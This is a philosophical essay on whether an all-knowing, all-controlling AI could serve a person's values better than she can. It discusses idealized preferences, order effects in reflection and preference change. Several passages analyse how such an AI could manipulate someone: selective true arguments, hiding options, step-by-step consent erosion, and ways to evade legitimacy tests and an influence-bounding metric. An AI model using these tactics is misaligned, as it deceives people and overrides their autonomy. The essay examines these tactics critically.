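Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be slower to do what people's distant future selves might ask for than to heed those selves' warnings. An 80% chance that they would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. Where the extrapolation was too chaotic, he thought a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. This is sensible, but it makes the claim more modest, because an AI built this way would improve on Ana's choices where her volition was easy to read and otherwise leave her alone.

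The full proposal concerns humanity as a whole. In a later statement of it, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. *CEV*, a forum discussion, notes that agreement gets harder the further the AI extrapolates. The same problem can arise with one person, because the more freely the AI lets Ana's possible selves develop, the less reason there is to expect them to agree.

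### Can one mind compare every life?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions may not be enough. She could live all the possible lives one after another and remember them, but her memories of earlier lives would change how she experienced later ones. Some of Ana's pleasure the first time she gets through a simple tune comes from never having done it before, and an adviser who remembered forty years of concerts couldn't feel that.

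The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She would then know how each life felt to someone living it. But she would also have many judgments, each made with tastes shaped by the life she was living at the time, and would need another standpoint to compare them. Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's own outlook limits which lives they can appreciate, so no one can appreciate them all from a single viewpoint.

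*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, rejects the assumption that the judge must never make a mistake. People do compare lives, and one commenter had no trouble preferring a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another suggested that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable. These are reasonable ways to save a theory of well-being, but both weaken the claim about the AI. If the adviser makes mistakes, the AI could do worse than Ana, and if some lives are incomparable, there is no highest-ranked life for it to give her.

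An AI might avoid the problem of memory by simulating a separate Ana for each life and asking each one how her life went, so that no single mind would have to remember every life. The AI would still have to combine their answers, and none of the Anas would have told it how much weight to give the others' answers.

### Why should the adviser's opinion count?

Even if the adviser reaches a verdict, Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions why anyone who thinks that people's own attitudes make things valuable should care about it. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time is independent of the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery wouldn't matter. On a subjectivist view, Ana's attitudes create value just as that watch would set the time, so it is unclear why improved attitudes should overrule the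 ones she has.

Subjectivists can answer that Ana wants the thing itself, whatever she wrongly believes about it. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol thinking it is gin doesn't want to drink petrol. This answer works well for Alfred's robot and Fred's boxes, but less well when learning more changes what Ana cares about for its own sake, because she wasn't mistaken about what she was getting. Enoch maintains the objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his answer to a reply by Sobel. The objection doesn't apply to someone who believes in objective values, because Ana's attitudes can then be right or wrong about something independent. But the AI would then need to know about those values, and complete information about Ana might not include them.

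Rosati's related worry about authority, as Beaulieu (1997) describes it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals about what sort of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that these ideals are among her motives, so the adviser can take them into account. This reply seems right but incomplete. If Ana wants to become more patient, the AI can read that wish in her mind, but it still has to decide how much the wish should count against her impatience.

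A fully informed Ana might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This other self can't explain the appeal but says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The other self may be seeing something precious, or may have become someone whose opinion no longer matters. Carlsmith would agree with him after the same transformation, but that doesn't show which is true, because successful brainwashing also leaves people agreeing with the result.

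### Ana reflects in two different orders

Ana's case can go wrong even in ordinary circumstances. Suppose she spends a month thinking about how much music should matter to her compared with her family. Her violin teacher never married and played in an orchestra for forty years. Her mother gave up singing when Ana was born and says she never missed it.

If Ana thinks about her teacher first, she comes to admire a life devoted to one difficult pursuit, and when she then thinks about her family, she sees her mother's talent going to waste. If she thinks about her family first, she comes to believe that the best part of a life is what people give up for each other, and her teacher then seems lonely. She considers the same facts and makes no logical error in either case, but she ends up with different values. Whichever values she ends up with, the others seem mistaken to her.

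A toy calculation shows how the order of Ana's thoughts can affect what she values, however long she reflects. Put her on a scale from 0, where only family matters, to 100, where only music does, and start her at 50. Thinking about her teacher moves her towards 100, and thinking about her family moves her towards 0. Suppose her early thoughts influence how she responds to later ones, so that the first moves her half of the way to that end of the scale, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. If she starts with her teacher, she goes to 75, then to 56.25. If she starts with her family, she goes to 25, then to 43.75. If she alternates between the two forever, she settles at about 58 in the first case and 42 in the second.

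The AI could remove the effect of order by making a simulated Ana give both lives equal weight, which would put her at 50 either way. But the AI would have chosen that rule for her, since the real Ana doesn't weigh the lives equally and doesn't reach 50 in either order.

Carlsmith doubts that anything could pick out the correct rule. The facts alone don't determine how Ana should balance her gut feelings against her principles. Her own opinions about how to reflect might settle it, but she may be torn about those too, and she might want to revise them if she disliked the conclusions they led to. Asking what rule a better-informed Ana would choose is circular, because somebody first has to choose a way of making her better informed. He compares this to a group that disagrees about voting systems and decides to choose one by a vote, using the best system.

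An AI with complete information can accurately predict both conclusions Ana could reach on reflection, and how sure she would feel about each. It may even know which she would reach if left alone, perhaps because her teacher is going to phone on the first morning. But it still has no reason to treat either conclusion as what she really values, and more data about her wouldn't supply one, because both predictions are already correct. This differs from the problem of inferring values from behaviour, where several hypotheses can fit the same data. The conclusion she would reach on her own has some claim to be hers, since nobody would have steered her there. But it depends on who phones first, which is a weak basis for overruling what she wants now, and an AI with total control would also be deciding who phones.

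Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and he thinks this would be true even if every way of reflecting led to the same values. When a friend was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary if no standard guides it. If he is right, though, the AI can't satisfy Ana's value on this question better than she can, because she doesn't have one yet.

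### Telling Ana how her reflection will end

Telling Ana what she would conclude might save her the month, but it could also change her conclusion. In 1960 the physicist Donald MacKay argued that such predictions have a limit, even if the brain is as mechanical as a clock. Suppose a scientist predicts someone's choice from a complete description of their brain. If the person hears the prediction and believes it, their brain changes, and the description is out of date. The scientist can try to allow for this by finding a prediction that would come true if the person believed it. But that prediction describes a brain that believes it, so a person who rejects it isn't making a mistake. MacKay concluded that people are never bound to accept a prediction of their choice before they make it, although an onlooker who keeps the prediction private can be right.

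Whether the AI can accurately tell Ana what she will choose depends on how she reacts to being told. If she is contrary, and chooses family when told she will choose music and vice versa, any definite prediction it gives her will be false. It could instead announce a probability. Suppose that when the AI tells her there is a chance *q* that she will choose music, she chooses it with probability 1 − *q*. The only accurate announcement is then *q* = 1/2, which isn't much use to her. More generally, if her response varies continuously with the announced probability, at least one announcement will be accurate. If she is suggestible, either prediction would come true once announced, and the AI would settle her values by deciding which to announce.

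MacKay's argument doesn't rule out the AI predicting Ana's conclusion without telling her and acting on it. Whether it should do so depends on whether its simulation of her reflection has the same authority as her own reflection. If she wants to know the total of her bills, the AI's sum is as good as hers. But if the AI correctly predicts that she would accept a marriage proposal, that doesn't make her engaged. Reflection seems to involve both finding things out and making commitments. Discovering that an orchestra takes beginners is like adding up the bills. Deciding whether to live more like her teacher or her mother is closer to accepting a proposal, so a prediction gives her only a good idea of what she would have decided.

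One could object that a sufficiently exact simulation of Ana really does reflect, so the simulated Ana has made the decision. But the real Ana has to live with the result, and she might reasonably treat the simulated Ana as an unusually well-placed adviser and still want to decide for herself.

### Humans who serve ants

Ana understands music and family, but a superintelligence would probably also have options for which she has no concepts. No human can give an example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, and writes short memoirs for these humans.

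The humans in the first memoir build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters to release and spear. In a later memoir, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may act only in ways the ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, which isn't enough, but they may not use an antifungal drug.

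In the case closest to idealized preferences, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light, so those ants can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated rate. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is even meaningful, because an ant that could understand the question would have to be very different from an ant. He adds that if the Council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

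Unlike an ant, Ana can learn and ask questions, so an AI might be able to explain a great deal to her. Conitzer considers whether humans could eventually understand anything important that a superintelligence worked out, but sees no good reason to be confident that they could. This may not matter much for Ana's evenings, but it matters more for the dominance argument, which requires the AI to find the highest-ranked of all the lives it could give her. If she couldn't understand that life, the AI is in the Council's position. It would know Ana far better than the Council knows the ants, but even a complete model of her mind might contain no opinion about that life, just as a perfect scan of an ant's brain wouldn't reveal an opinion about spaceships.

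### Acting when the possible endings disagree

The AI could act only where all the conclusions Ana might plausibly reach on reflection agree. Carlsmith points out that hardly any version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, however much they differed about other things. Whether Ana reflects first on her teacher or on her family, she ends up wanting to keep her violin in good repair and visit her mother, and thinking that eight film nights in ten is too many. An AI that helped with these things would improve her present life without deciding which version of her was right. This is good support for a limited form of the claim, but it doesn't settle whether she should move abroad to study music. In such cases, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open and wait for her decision. Agreement can also mislead if every version of Ana has met the same dangerously persuasive idea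 while reflecting.

The AI could also give each ending a weight and choose whatever did best on average. Suppose 60% of Ana's possible reflections end with music first and 40% with family first. The music versions rate studying abroad 10 points better than staying, and the family versions rate it 20 points worse. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should stay. But there is no obvious reason to think a point means the same to both groups. If the AI rescales the ratings so that each version cares equally about the choice, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and she should go. The percentages are also disputable. The AI might count every order in which Ana could think things over (3,628,800 orders for ten topics), or only those likely to occur if it left her alone. It might not be able to tell which to use, even if it knew everything about her mind.

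A third possibility is that the AI helps Ana reflect and leaves the conclusion to her. *Know thyself* imagines a "magic AI-powered mirror" that lets people see much more of their own thinking, perhaps as a map of thoughts and emotions that changes while they watch. The same technology could help somebody manipulate them, though the essay suggests that it might also help them notice manipulation. The mirror could show Ana that her conclusion depends on whose life she considers first. She would probably want to know that, and she is unlikely to discover it alone, because once she has considered the lives in one order, she can't come to the question fresh and try another.

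How much help she should want depends partly on how settled her values are. If she has no idea how to weigh music against family, she has little to lose from a long and open-ended reflection. But if she is sure that her family comes first, that reflection might make her lose a conviction she would now fight to keep, so she might ask only for a check of her facts.

For this to work, the AI would have to give up some control, because if it showed Ana only the parts of herself that it selected, it would still be choosing for her. She might well satisfy her values better with such help, but she would be the one satisfying them, and the claim is that the AI could do so better than she can.

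## Which changes in what a person wants count as their own

Even an AI that only helped Ana reflect would change her, since people who spend years in someone's company come to want different things. This is a problem for the claim that an AI could satisfy her values better than she can. If the AI succeeds whenever Ana's life matches her preferences, it can succeed by changing either one. It could help her play the violin more often, or it could lead her to want exactly the evenings she already has. She gets everything she wants in both cases, and changing her preferences is probably easier.

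A company that judges a product by how much people use it has a milder version of this problem. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), once an AI system can change how strong people's preferences are or which options seem feasible to them, purchases and engagement are no longer independent evidence that people are better off.

Judging the AI by the preferences Ana has today would rule out the trick, but it would also count every later change as a loss. If she was about to fall in love with chamber music, an AI judged this way would have a reason to stop her. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To meet both requirements, someone has to be able to tell which changes are legitimate.

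### Five ways that preferences change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list five routes by which preferences change. The examples here are Ana's.

| Route | Example | Could an AI treat the change as better information about values she already had? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She finds out that a local orchestra takes beginners, and wants to join | Usually |
| Reflection | She notices that two of her ambitions conflict, and gives one up | Sometimes |
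| Adaptation | The orchestra rejects her, and she stops wanting to join | No |
| Drift | Over ten years she loses interest in Bach and can't say why | No |
| Volition | She listens to jazz every evening in order to come to love it | No |

Changes that come from learning are the easiest for a defender of the claim to account for. The AI can assume that Ana has fixed values she doesn't fully know, and aim at her idealized preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach might extend to reflection if the AI models Ana as a reasoner with limited time. The extension works when she is resolving a plain contradiction, but not when she could resolve it in several ways and the order of her thoughts determines which one she chooses.

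When Ana's preferences change through adaptation, drift or volition, the new ones are neither better informed nor more rational than the old ones. For example, if she teaches herself to love jazz, an AI with complete information that searched her mind beforehand would have found only a wish to love jazz, because the love itself didn't exist yet.

Even learning doesn't fit the table neatly. When people discover what they find pleasant, they sometimes start to value it for its own sake, so one discovery can both teach Ana about her values and change them.

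### Sour grapes

It can be hard for an observer to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose the orchestra turns Ana down, and a month later she says orchestras are dull. She may have learned something about orchestras, or she may be consoling herself.

The political theorist Jon Elster made adaptive preferences a standard topic with *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. The fox's desire changes without his noticing, because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant. Elster suggested that one can often detect this kind of change by bringing the option back. If Ana's longing returns on the day the orchestra offers her a place, she had adapted rather than learned that orchestras bore her.

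This test is useful, and an AI with complete information wouldn't have to make the offer, since it could predict her response. But the test probably misses the worst cases. Someone who has gone without schooling for forty years may turn it down when it is finally offered, because they have permanently adapted to going without it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, are known for the worry that people who have never had much may want little, and that their satisfaction is then poor evidence that they live well.

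Adapting what you want to the options you have isn't always bad. A violinist who loses a finger may be right to take up singing, but in her case an accident took away the option. An AI with total control decides which options Ana sees, so it can produce an engineered preference without directly altering her mind. It only has to make every orchestra within fifty miles appear full, and she will adjust her own preferences in response.

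### Experiences that Ana can't judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses parenthood as her main example of what she calls a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have known without it, and changes their central preferences and goals. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that people who decide whether to have a child by projecting what it would be like for them do not choose rationally, whatever they decide.

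A defender of the claim can accept all of this and say that it strengthens the case for the AI. Ana can't know what motherhood would be like for her, but an AI might learn this from other people's cases or by simulating her.

Several philosophers think that even ordinary people know more than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that this partial knowledge often lets people assign probabilities to how desirable the new ones would be. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can make a fair guess from green and red ones. Others point to babysitting or raising a much younger sibling as sources of partial knowledge about parenthood. Paul answers that if someone's past has taught them that much, becoming a parent isn't transformative for them. This saves her definition but narrows her conclusion, because an AI that had studied millions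 of parents would find few experiences wholly unfamiliar.

The AI would still have to know which parents Ana resembles, and complete information about Ana doesn't include those parents' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses invented figures to illustrate a point by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one can't conclude that her own chance of calling it miraculous is 50%. An AI could probably predict whether Ana would decline, but some other trait might matter more, and perhaps nobody has recorded it.

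Parents' reports may also have a bias that collecting more reports wouldn't correct. Elizabeth Harman thinks people can rationally rely on such testimony, but she discusses an objection in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015). Parents are reasonably glad that their children exist, even if their own lives are worse as a result, and this gladness may lead them to overlook that their lives are worse. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust people about the value of their lives.

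Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, though a humane one that drinks only the blood of farm animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. They may be right, or the bite may simply make people glad they were bitten. Asking more vampires wouldn't help you find out which, because they would say the same thing in either case.

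Simulation is a better answer for the AI, which could run an exact copy of Ana through ten years of motherhood and read the result instead of finding people like her. If the copy really has experiences, this largely answers Paul's point about knowledge, at least for the AI, but not her point about personal change, because the simulated mother judges her life by priorities that motherhood gave her. The AI would learn that Ana now dreads losing her evenings and that after ten years she would find that worry absurd. As with the two orders of reflection, accurate predictions don't settle which Ana's priorities the AI should follow.

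Paul advises people to base such choices on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. An AI can't make that discovery for Ana. If she wants it, she has to have the child, and a full report from a simulation might even spoil it.

### Which Ana should decide?

The philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed a person who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. He concluded that how people would feel about a life they aren't leading is irrelevant to what they should choose. So if Ana has the child, it doesn't matter what the childless Ana would have thought of her. The choice seems to depend on how each life looks to the person living it.

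That is sensible advice for someone choosing between marriage and single life, but an AI could exploit it in its simplest form. If an AI engineers a woman to adore films, she will rate her life of watching them more highly than any actual violinist rates hers, because violinists are sometimes unhappy with their lives. A rule that compares lives by how people rate their own therefore needs some limit on how people come to be so pleased with them.

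In a 2019 book, Richard Pettigrew treats a choice of this kind like a group decision among a person's past, present and future selves. Each self gets a weight, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted average rating. Suppose Ana has always rated a life of violin at 80 and a life of films at 20. If the AI leaves her preferences alone, she will later rate her violin life at 70. If it engineers a love of films, she will later rate her film life at 100. Let *w* be the share of the weight given to her past and present selves. The violin scores 80*w* + 70(1 − *w*) and films score 20*w* + 100(1 − *w*), so films win whenever *w* is less than one third.

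If each of Ana's twenty adult years so far counts as much as each of the thirty ahead of her, *w* is 0.4 and the violin scores higher than films, 74 to 68. If her past years count for nothing and this year counts as one year out of thirty-one, films score higher, 97 to 70. The right weights may not be anywhere in her mind, and if the AI asked her for them, her present self would be deciding how much her present self should count.

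Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have another objection to dividing people up by time: a person is an agent who makes plans and carries them out over many years, not a collection of moments with separate opinions. Ana practises scales this year because she means to play in a quartet in three years. An AI that treated the later Ana as another voter could miss that the earlier Ana had made her a sort of promise. This seems a good reason to distrust very quick or unexplained changes, but it leaves open how long a promise should bind her.

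### The argument about Lars

CelestAI, the AI in *Friendship is Optimal*, leaves the businessman Lars to a life of simple pleasures after he uploads. In February 2014, two readers argued on a forum about whether CelestAI had treated him well.

One reader thought CelestAI had failed Lars, because he could have had a far richer life and it did nothing to strengthen him. This reader wanted an AI to let people be dissatisfied sometimes, so that they would ask what else they might want. The other reader defended leaving Lars alone, arguing that nobody has a duty to keep improving and that someone could be happy with how he lives, and happy to be that sort of person, and have no further wish for an AI to appeal to.

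According to the defender, an AI may try to change someone's mind by telling him facts he doesn't know, challenging him to resolve a conflict between his preferences, or offering him new moral arguments. It may not hum a tune that happens to trigger a fault in his brain and overwrite what he cares about. The defender's reason was that someone who changes because of an argument is still recognisably continuing his own life, while the tune replaces him with someone else. The defender admitted that this boundary doesn't exist in nature, but argued that it is enough that people care which side of it they are on.

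The critic replied that a much more capable mind wouldn't need the tune. No one is perfectly consistent, and the AI could use Lars's inconsistencies to change what he wants, one permitted step at a time, until he wants whatever it chooses. Humans couldn't define "hacking" exactly enough to forbid it. The critic also saw no rational reason to prefer one route over another if Lars ends up wanting the same things.

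A calculation supports the critic's view of what permitted steps can do. Suppose Lars thinks the odds are even that a more ambitious life would suit him better. There are twenty true considerations, ten on each side, and each should shift his odds by a factor of 1.5. If he hears all twenty, he ends up back at even odds. If the AI mentions only the ten that favour ambition, his odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and he is 98% sure, even though everything the AI told him was true and relevant. If Lars knew the AI was being selective, he could adjust for it, but to do so correctly he would need a good idea of what it had left out.

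So a list of permitted methods won't protect Lars, but that doesn't make all routes equally good. Long chains of ordinary steps also lead to changes that people are happy to call their own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee and then dinner with them, yet after decades together people find that they want things they couldn't have imagined at the start. Lars's case is different because the AI decided in advance what he would end up wanting and chose every step to get him there.

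*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related distinction between rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, and the kind of philosophical practice that goes back to Socrates. The paper describes the latter as the only general model so far of systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. In Lars's case, the difference might show in how the AI responded to a good objection. A Socratic partner would have to consider it and might end up agreeing with him, while an AI set on a particular conclusion would look for another way to persuade him.

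A rule about an AI's aims is harder to enforce than a rule about its methods, because two AIs could say the same words to Lars with different aims. The rule about aims still seems better for an AI that is much smarter than the person it talks to, because an AI that doesn't need Lars to reach any particular conclusion has no reason to search for loopholes in the list of permitted methods.

Some legitimate influence does aim at a particular result. Ana's teacher wants her to love Bach and chooses pieces to encourage it. But Ana is protected because she can stop going to lessons and because her teacher isn't nearly persuasive enough to be sure of succeeding, and total control removes both protections.

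Lars is also a poor example for his defender. He may be perfectly content as a pony, but he asked for the change because CelestAI had arranged for him to be miserable, not because facts and arguments had persuaded him.

### Four tests and how an AI could pass them

The person's attitude to a change might settle whether it is legitimate if neither the new preference nor the list of methods does. Proposals usually rely on consent beforehand, endorsement afterwards, openness about the method, or a process the person accepts. Each criterion rules out some abuses but not all.

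Suppose the AI offers Ana a pleasant holiday if she lets it reduce how much she cares about music by one point on a scale of 100. She knows exactly what will happen and agrees. The next week it makes the same offer, which looks slightly better to her because she now values music slightly less. After a hundred holidays she doesn't care about music at all. She consented to every step, but at the beginning she would have refused the whole series. Asking for her consent to the whole series in advance would prevent this, but it would also prevent many good changes, because people often can't foresee them well enough to consent. Someone who sets out to love jazz, for example, has only a vague idea that there is something in it worth loving.

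Endorsement afterwards is easier to engineer, because the AI can give Ana a craving for films and also make her grateful for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations between people and chatbots, uses a more careful version of this test. Its instructions for identifying people who have taken on values from an AI exclude genuine moral learning, in which the person thinks over the AI's view, integrates it, and feels that the result authentically represents their values. They count regret as a warning sign only if it is about the values themselves and connected to the conversation. These are reasonable things to look for in a transcript, because the chatbot usually can't control what the person says next month. But an AI with total control could make sure that Ana thought the matter over, felt that the new values were authentically hers, and had no regrets.

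Openness alone fails because people can understand an influence and still be swayed by it. Suppose the AI tells Ana that it will show her a film trailer at nine every evening, because that is when she is most tired and least able to resist. It explains the psychology and shows her the data, but the trailers still work, much as advertising works on people who understand it. Openness does help if Ana can switch the trailers off at six o'clock, before she gets tired, though most of the protection then comes from the switch.

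The remaining possibility is that a change counts as a person's own because of how it came about. One of the posts on the value change problem compares a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz, and listens for weeks until he loves it, with a woman whose cult instils the same love in her with drugs and psychological pressure. According to the post, the difference lies in how far each of them directed the process, and whether they could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz because a video site keeps recommending it, and the post counts this as partly legitimate, which seems right.

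An AI could defeat this test by first changing which kinds of influence a person accepts. It could give Ana a button that stops its influence at once, then spend a month convincing her that sensible people let a wiser mind form their tastes. She would then accept the process and never press the button. The defender of Lars anticipated this, and said that an AI doesn't make its methods acceptable by first overwriting someone's preference about methods. Ana would have to accept the process by the standards she held before the AI began to influence them.

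That is the most promising of the four tests, but it judges every later change by Ana's earlier standards, which may be mistaken. A girl brought up in the cult might believe that reading outsiders' books is a corrupt way to form opinions. By her standards, a librarian who lent her one would be manipulating her.

An AI could be required to pass several tests together. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes that the more powerfully a system influences preferences, the stricter its requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility, independent measures of well-being, and people's ability to contest what it does. This makes sense for a video site, which people can close and outsiders can study. An AI with total control would have the heaviest burden of proof, and Ana could contest its actions only if she could complain to someone it didn't control.

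### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn some of these tests into mathematical constraints. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All four change as people interact with the world and with AI. Their AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, but it may use only policies that satisfy five proposed "meta-preferences", which are limits on how it may change the person.

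One is inner coherence, which limits how much the layers may conflict. Ana's wants favour films by 80% to 20%, and her identity favours the violin by the same margin. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure this conflict, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is about 0.28 bits here. It would fall to zero if Ana's wants moved to match her identity, but also if the AI persuaded her that she wasn't a musician. Kanwal and Tran describe coherence as bringing choices into line with deeper commitments, but the measure is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish this from changing the commitments to fit the choices.

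Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied Ana may be when she looks back at the end of the period. It depends on endorsement after the change, so the engineered film lover passes it. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow. This would rule out the AI that pretended every orchestra was full, but not one that chose whether Ana thought about her teacher or her mother first, because she makes no factual mistake in either order. A fourth constraint, empowerment, requires the AI to keep more of her options open when its picture of her preferences is less certain or less settled.

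Bounded influence is the most useful of the five against an engineered preference. Write θₜ for Ana's preferences at time *t*. The AI compares what it expects θₜ to be under its own policy with what it would expect under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention, and calls the distance between them Δ(*t*). Two limits then apply:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*
- the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period ≤ *B*

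Suppose that on the earlier scale, where 0 means only family matters to Ana and 100 means only music does, she would stay at 50 under the baseline, and δ is 10. The AI may then never act in a way that is expected to take her above 60 or below 40. The formula limits how far she is from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change. The AI could therefore move her from 50 to 60 overnight, but could not bring her to 61 over twenty years.

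This rule is probably better than a speed limit because it deals with the critic's argument about Lars. It measures his distance from where he would otherwise have been, so a chain of tiny permitted steps can't take him far. The critic's complaint that rules of this kind push people towards never changing is partly fair here. Ana may change as much as she likes on her own, but the rule forbids the AI's help if that help would turn her into a serious musician at 80. Lasting changes also use more of the budget *B*. A 10-point shift uses 120 points if it persists for twelve months but 10 if it wears off after one, so good teaching uses a lot of the budget because its effects last.

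The formula also misses some kinds of influence, because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over the ways things might turn out. If an AI tossed a coin, then pushed Ana to 100 on heads and to 0 on tails, the average would stay at 50, and the measured influence would be zero under both limits. Measuring the distance separately for each outcome would detect this influence.

The answer also depends on the baseline used for comparison. For an AI that controls what Ana senses, the natural baseline is to relay the world to her unaltered. Kanwal and Tran allow others, suggesting that an educational AI could be compared with a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since leaving those preferences alone preserves the harm. They concede that a model that lets preferences change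 can't determine what the AI should do without a further judgement about which changes are improvements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make that judgement part of an assistant's role. They think a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant, by standards that people agree on, instead of treating the user's preferences as its target. A good assistant lets someone's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating them. When Ana asks about having a child, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about the answer, without pretending to know which life is best or trying to optimise hers. An ordinary assistant could then leave her alone to think, but an AI with total control can't quite do that, because it also has to decide whether she next hears her brother's baby laughing or crying.

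## What can be proved about inferring values from behaviour and thoughts

An AI that arranges Ana's whole life needs an exact account of what she values, while an assistant that stays neutral about whether she should have a child doesn't. Computer scientists study a simplified version of this AI's problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step as a formal stand-in for what someone values, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that in the inverse problem, the machine observes the behaviour and has to work out the reward function.

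Many theorems in this field are about identifiability, which is whether any amount of a given kind of data could single out one reward function. They are well suited to the claim because both leave out the practical difficulty of collecting data.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. In each state, the person takes an action and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what the person does in each state.

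In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, P_π for the table of probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy, P_a for the same table when the person takes action *a* instead, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*:

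(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state. The condition is therefore that they could never gain by changing their next action.

Setting every reward to zero always satisfies the condition, because every policy is then equally good. Usually many other reward functions satisfy it too. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the person's behaviour fits the rejected functions just as well.

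Allowing for random mistakes helps, though less than one might expect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider someone whose choices are partly random, as in the formula that assigned films a higher utility for Ana. The frequencies then show how strongly she leans towards each option. But the first theorem in the paper shows that one environment still leaves a great deal open. Pick any numbers v(s) for how good it is to be in each state, counting everything that follows. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both those numbers and the observed policy:

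f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here λ measures how random her choices are, π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state *s′*, and the sum is over every possible *s′*. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The policy supplies only four independent probabilities per state, or 400 numbers, so 100 remain free.

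In Ana's case, the missing numbers concern the future. With λ = 1, films still beat the violin by 1.39 points, counting tonight and everything afterwards. If tonight's practice leads nowhere, she finds films 1.39 points better tonight. If practising makes her future 2.7 points better, she must find films 4.09 points better tonight and be practising for the sake of her future. Both accounts predict that she practises two evenings in ten. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no method of estimation can solve this problem, because the rival reward functions would generate data with the same distribution.

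### An observer who can change the environment

An AI could tell the two accounts apart by changing what practice leads to. Suppose Ana learns that she has to give up the violin next week, so tonight's practice can't lead to anything. Her probability of choosing the violin stays at 1 in 5 if she was practising for the sake of practice itself, but drops to about 1 in 60 if she was practising for the future.

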